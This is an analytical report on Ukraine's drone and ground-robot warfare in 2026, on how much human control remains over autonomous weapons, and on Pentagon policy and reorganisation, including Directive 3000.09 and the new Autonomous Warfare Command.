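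The Institute for the Study of War wrote that there was "no single reason" for Ukraine's success. Ukraine had introduced corps headquarters that planned operations better, and had made all its units use Delta, software that combines drone video and other sensor data on one map. It had spent months destroying Russian air defences and killing the operators of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation. By April a Ukrainian official claimed that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. On 1 February SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink, which disrupted their command and drone operations. The institute called this a catalyst rather than the main cause, because the Ukrainian counterattacks in the south had started by 29 January.

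It does not discuss ground robots as a cause, but the causes it lists fit Tucker's argument that Ukraine reorganised around drones, perhaps better than they fit his headline, "Thanks largely to robots". The Kyiv Independent also attributed the change to several factors, though it gave more weight to Starlink and to data-driven management by the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

Estimates of how sharply the war had turned differ. By the institute's count, Russia took 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down 70% from 9.76 a year earlier. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project cited by the Kyiv Independent, showed a fall of only about a fifth, from 827 square kilometres to 672.

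To show how fast Ukraine's fortunes had changed, Tucker recalled that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified in March that Russia had the "upper hand". But Russia's advance was already slowing by then, and in late February Ukraine had retaken more land than it lost. American intelligence may have been out of date, or it may have given more weight to factors that a few months of slower Russian advances don't change. The Kyiv Independent lists several: a very long front with almost no reserves behind it, exhausted infantry, rising desertion, and a Russian plan to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026.

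### Stripes against the camera

The institute also warned that Ukraine's lead in mid-range strikes would not last, since Russia would very likely find countermeasures. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) describes one that appeared almost immediately, the vivid zebra stripes seen on Russian military vehicles in June.

Target-recognition software learns what a truck looks like from a large set of labelled pictures. Todd Humphreys, who works at the lab, explained that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles those pictures. The software may then misclassify the truck or miss it. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Russia would then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. Repainting a truck is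 cheap, but Ukrainian drones film Russian vehicles every day, so new training pictures shouldn't be hard to find.

The stripes are a problem for drones that search a road by themselves. They should do much less against terminal guidance, which only has to follow a target the pilot has locked on to.

### The front in late 2026

According to its description, Tucker's July film shows Ukrainians recapturing territory with robots "while risking fewer humans". Operation Vivaldi, the 3rd Army Corps' counteroffensive near the eastern town of Lyman from March to October, is a good test of that claim. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) describes a heavy drone airlifting a ground robot into battle, apparently the first air assault by robots alone. The operation reversed 18 months of Russian gains in the area.

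Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers then had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) points out in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that the soldiers' armoured vehicles had reached Russian fortifications unharmed and took this as a sign that Ukrainian drones dominated the sector, according to Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*. An officer in the corps emphasised the strikes on Russian command posts and communications, in Zoria (2026), *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots*. The corps claims a gain of 277 square kilometres, while Axe puts it at about 88, possibly because the corps includes contested ground that neither side controlled.

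Russia had a small net loss of territory across the whole front in both September and October. Analysts disagree about whether it gained or lost territory in November. The Institute for the Study of War calculated a Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, as Smart and Pfarrer report. The Black Bird Group, which also tracks the war, calculated a loss of 88 square kilometres, according to Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. Both changes are small compared with the roughly 400 square kilometres a month that Russia was taking in 2025.

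Russia's advance had more or less stopped, but Ukraine was not pushing the Russians out. Few people had expected the advance to stop a year earlier, and Tucker was early to report it. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas was over, but found that Ukraine had gained no ground in the last week of November and its operations had probably paused. Russia still held the initiative around the town of Dobropillia, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

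Ukraine's position in the air was worse. Tucker's Prague article opened with the interception of about 90% of the drones and missiles in a Russian barrage, but this combined rate is a poor measure of defence against ballistic missiles, which are far too fast for cheap interceptor drones. Ukraine depends mainly on American Patriot missiles to stop them, and the same article quoted President Zelenskyy complaining that Washington must "act quicker" to supply more. By November Russia had shifted towards concentrated ballistic salvos against cities, a change The New Voice of Ukraine linked to Russian losses on the ground. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reported three consecutive daytime strikes as Russia stepped up its attacks on Kyiv and other cities.

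## Human control and the lessons the Pentagon drew, 2026

The Ukrainians whom Patrick Tucker interviewed in the spring of 2026 expected people to keep approving attacks, but differed widely on how much control that meant. An official of the 3rd Army Corps, the unit behind the 45-day robot mission, told him that a soldier must control "everything that happens in war". Davyd Aloian of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council looked forward to about ten people approving the interception of Russian drones, after which software would do the rest. That June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The department spent the rest of the year reorganising its drone programmes, using Ukraine as a main example.

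### Approving one attack, or hundreds

The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Tucker in the Washington Technology article that Ukraine restricts its armed ground robots because its forces still operate where civilians live, including children and elderly people. She said that letting a robot decide to kill there "would be a very dangerous development" and that Ukrainians are against it. Kateryna Bondar had said a year earlier that nobody had found a way for software to tell a soldier from a civilian, which supports Kryzhanivska's concern.

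The network Aloian described to Defense One targets drones rather than people. Sensors and AI detect and identify Russian drones, and interceptor drones wait at scattered sites. A person in Kyiv, Lviv or even another country approves the interception, and the interceptor flies to the target by itself. A mistaken attack on a drone usually wastes an interceptor, whereas a mistaken attack on a person may kill a civilian. It is therefore consistent for Ukraine to be stricter about ground robots than about interceptors. The danger with interceptors is that the software could misidentify a crewed aircraft as a drone.

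Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but how useful that is depends on how much time the person has and what they can see. Three to six people now work on a single FPV strike, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Bondar and Matt Mande. They include a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

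Ten people approving interceptions for a whole country would have to work much faster. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, by the same paper's count, or roughly 170 a day. If a day's drones arrived within one hour, each of the ten would have to make 17 decisions, with about three and a half minutes for each. That is probably enough time to check a track on a map. In a raid four times as large, they would have less than a minute for each decision, even if all ten were on duty and no drone needed a second interceptor.

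More time would not help someone who sees only what the network displays. If the software has mislabelled an aircraft, the display will be wrong too, and the person's approval adds no independent check. Brookings recounts an example from March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, when the crew of a US Army Patriot air-defence system fired at what it assumed was an Iraqi missile designed to destroy air defences. Although Patriots had human crews, they shot down two friendly aircraft early in that war, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017) blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures.

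Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI that proposes targets may move faster than people can check, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. People also make targeting mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, begins his case for human judgment with his own Ranger platoon, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains in 2009. A fair comparison would be between a machine and soldiers who have been fighting that long.

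Operators may be able to do little about any of this by the time they receive a weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for certifying such weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That seems right for Aloian's network, whose designers will decide whether the ten people see raw sensor data or only a label, and whether an interceptor waits for an answer or launches when nobody objects.

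### How autonomous is the V2U?

Russia may already be using less human control than Ukraine. The usual example is the V2U, an attack drone that Bondar and Mande call fully autonomous. They say Russia is developing it without the ethical or regulatory limits that apply in the West.

The paper makes conflicting claims about how far Russia has got. It says in one passage that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. It defines this as a drone's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. Later, it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both claims could be true if the V2U chooses its own targets but can't do everything else on the list. It would then be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which depends only on selecting and attacking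 targets. But the paper doesn't make this distinction, and it describes no attack in which a V2U picked the target.

The V2U is probably the group-flying drone that Russia was still testing in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia has experimented with such drones, but little that it uses them routinely. CSIS relies on the claim of routine use to argue that the United States must start experimenting now. It recommends doing so in American training exercises, which would be sensible even if the V2U proved disappointing.

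### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive requires a review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them or require a human in the loop. The human judgment it requires can come well before an attack, when a commander decides where and when to switch a weapon on. The US military has owned weapons that work this way for decades. ARI lists the Patriot, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Phalanx, a ship's gun for close-in defence, all of which can select and attack targets by themselves under defined conditions.

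Most of the Ukrainian systems that Defense One covered do not meet the definition. An FPV drone with terminal guidance does not qualify because the pilot chooses the target. Aloian's interceptors would probably not qualify either, as long as someone approves each target, however quickly. A V2U that chose its own targets would meet the definition.

The 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the Pentagon notice in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Everstine reports in *DOD Revises Policy On Autonomous Systems Development* that the revision was meant to speed up the fielding of autonomy and make oversight easier, and that it set up a working group.

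In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, Trump gave the department until 3 September, 90 days, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to build in human control. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

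Trump's memorandum suggests what the update might contain. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would formally meet that definition, but once a drone is in the last seconds of its dive, corrective action may only be possible afterwards.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific about "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The phrase had never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, people must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice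 of targets, and the Pentagon must keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. The requirement to intervene is also hard to meet under jamming, the main reason for autonomy in Ukraine, because an operator without a radio link can't stop the drone. Onboard limits could partly solve this by making a drone abandon its attack if it lost the target, left a set area or ran past a time limit. But someone sets these limits before launch, so they wouldn't help if a civilian walked into view during the final approach.

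### Whether the directive should cover software

Bondar and Mande want the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that officials still picture a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. If such a program picks a target and sends its coordinates to a drone with no AI on board, no person has chosen the target, but an official who examined only the drone would find nothing autonomous about it. CSIS would therefore count the program as a weapon too, if it can select and engage targets without an operator.

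The logic is good, because the directive's test concerns what the human does, regardless of what the weapon is made of. But the paper also says the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than selecting and engaging targets. That could include a program that routes ammunition trucks or tidies up a map, and reviewers would then have less time for dangerous programs.

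Bondar and Mande write that software "will soon" select and attack targets without a human in the loop, which means that it doesn't yet. Delta, the Ukrainian system they present as the model, tracks drones, identifies friendly forces and analyses video. In their account of an FPV strike, a commander still makes the decision. Their prediction is a reason to settle the rule early, but it isn't evidence that Ukraine has already handed the decision to software.

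In July, Just Security published a more cautious proposal, arguing that the directive needs tighter definitions but not an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The two positions are closer than they sound, since adding a sentence that the existing test applies to software as well as hardware would address the strongest part of the CSIS argument without changing the rest of the directive.

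### A new office and a new command

While the policy was under revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed who buys the drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), published in Defense One in July, reported that he had created an office for uncrewed systems. He did so in a memo of 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The office answers to the deputy secretary and controls programmes for small and medium drones, ground robots, most uncrewed boats, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarms. It has no authority over the largest existing weapons programmes or over how commanders use any of these systems in operations.

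Within those limits, the office has unusually wide powers. Its director can redirect the services' budget requests, decide what their contracting offices prioritize, set technical standards and stop any system from entering service. The director also writes the safety certification standards and decides when a system is ready for mass production, so an office with orders to move fast will judge whether its own products are safe enough. That makes an outside check more important, but the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would have the independent office test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions.

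The new office also took charge of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, 240 times as much, by CSIS's figures.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described it as the military's 12th combatant command, the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. In April Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a sub-unified command, which would sit beneath a combatant command. Two weeks after the announcement, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component.

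*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth named Ukraine as his model. He said its lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a military needs a system built to adapt. He wants to join buying and fighting in one organisation, move decisions and money closer to front-line units, and give troops careers in robotics. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to get the command running.

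The Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation that Congress has not passed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the project's leaders set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers and 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. If Congress does not pass a law, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on each engagement than the United States does. Neither the mission nor the deadlines that Vincent reports mention human control.

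Tucker (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, that the Pentagon does have its own experience to draw on. The Patriot shootdowns are an obvious starting point because humans approved them under time pressure. Maven, which began by finding objects in drone footage, offers a different kind of lesson. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made its successor, the Maven Smart System, an official long-term programme and in effect the backbone of the military's shared command network. CSIS doubts that the system suits this role, because its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones at once.

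### Which lessons carry over

Ground robots are a good test of whether the Pentagon is learning from Ukraine. Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One in November, in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys. According to Washington Monthly (2026), armies tried crude ground robots nearly a century ago, but Ukraine was the first to make them work at scale, by shrinking and simplifying the old designs and adding modern software. Kyiv's goal is 50,000 robots a year. Kryzhanivska puts the price at $10,000 to $30,000 each, so a year's purchase would cost roughly $500 million to $1.5 billion.

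American efforts are at a much earlier stage. At African Lion 2026, a large US-led exercise, the Seattle company Overland AI deployed two of its autonomous vehicles, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026). A vehicle that drives itself needs less of an operator's attention, and jamming is less likely to strand it. Software that steers around obstacles would also shorten the operator's training.

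A robot that costs five times as much as a cheaper one has to complete about five times as many supply runs before it is destroyed, or the army pays more for every load it delivers. Better navigation might make that possible by keeping the robot out of ditches, but it does little once an FPV drone has found the robot. The Pentagon should probably buy some of both kinds and count the losses. The usual mistake, as with Skydio's early drones, is to set the requirements before anyone has tried the machine in combat.

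Part of the case for uncrewed systems doesn't depend on Ukraine. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the US military used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the plane's two crew members, according to CSIS. A military that goes to such lengths to rescue its people has a strong reason to send machines instead. That reason supports remote control as much as autonomy, and remote control was enough for the 45-day mission. Ukraine doesn't intend its ground robots to replace soldiers, as a Modern War Institute article points out.

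Ukraine's way of organising will be harder to copy. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added applications one at a time as units asked for more, and connected modern drones and sensors before older military networks. The American services began with a grand plan to connect everything, and each has since built its own version. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta links every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson for a coding sprint to get their systems to exchange data.

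Bondar and Mande admit that Ukraine had an advantage here because it could build from scratch. The United States has ships and aircraft that will serve for decades, and a network that left them out would be of limited use in the Pacific. Although Bondar and Mande blame top-down planning for the problem, they recommend making a single organization in Washington responsible for the work. Hegseth's reforms have the same tension. He promises to push decisions down to front-line units, but his June memo moved budgets, standards and contracting up to one office, and nobody may open a new online drone marketplace without that office's approval.

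Central control isn't necessarily a mistake. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and units can choose among them partly because Delta gives them a common system to connect to. A Pentagon office would be following that example if it set the standards for connecting drones and let units choose which ones to use. If it also chooses the drones, American units will still have to wait for Washington to make changes that Ukrainian units make in weeks.
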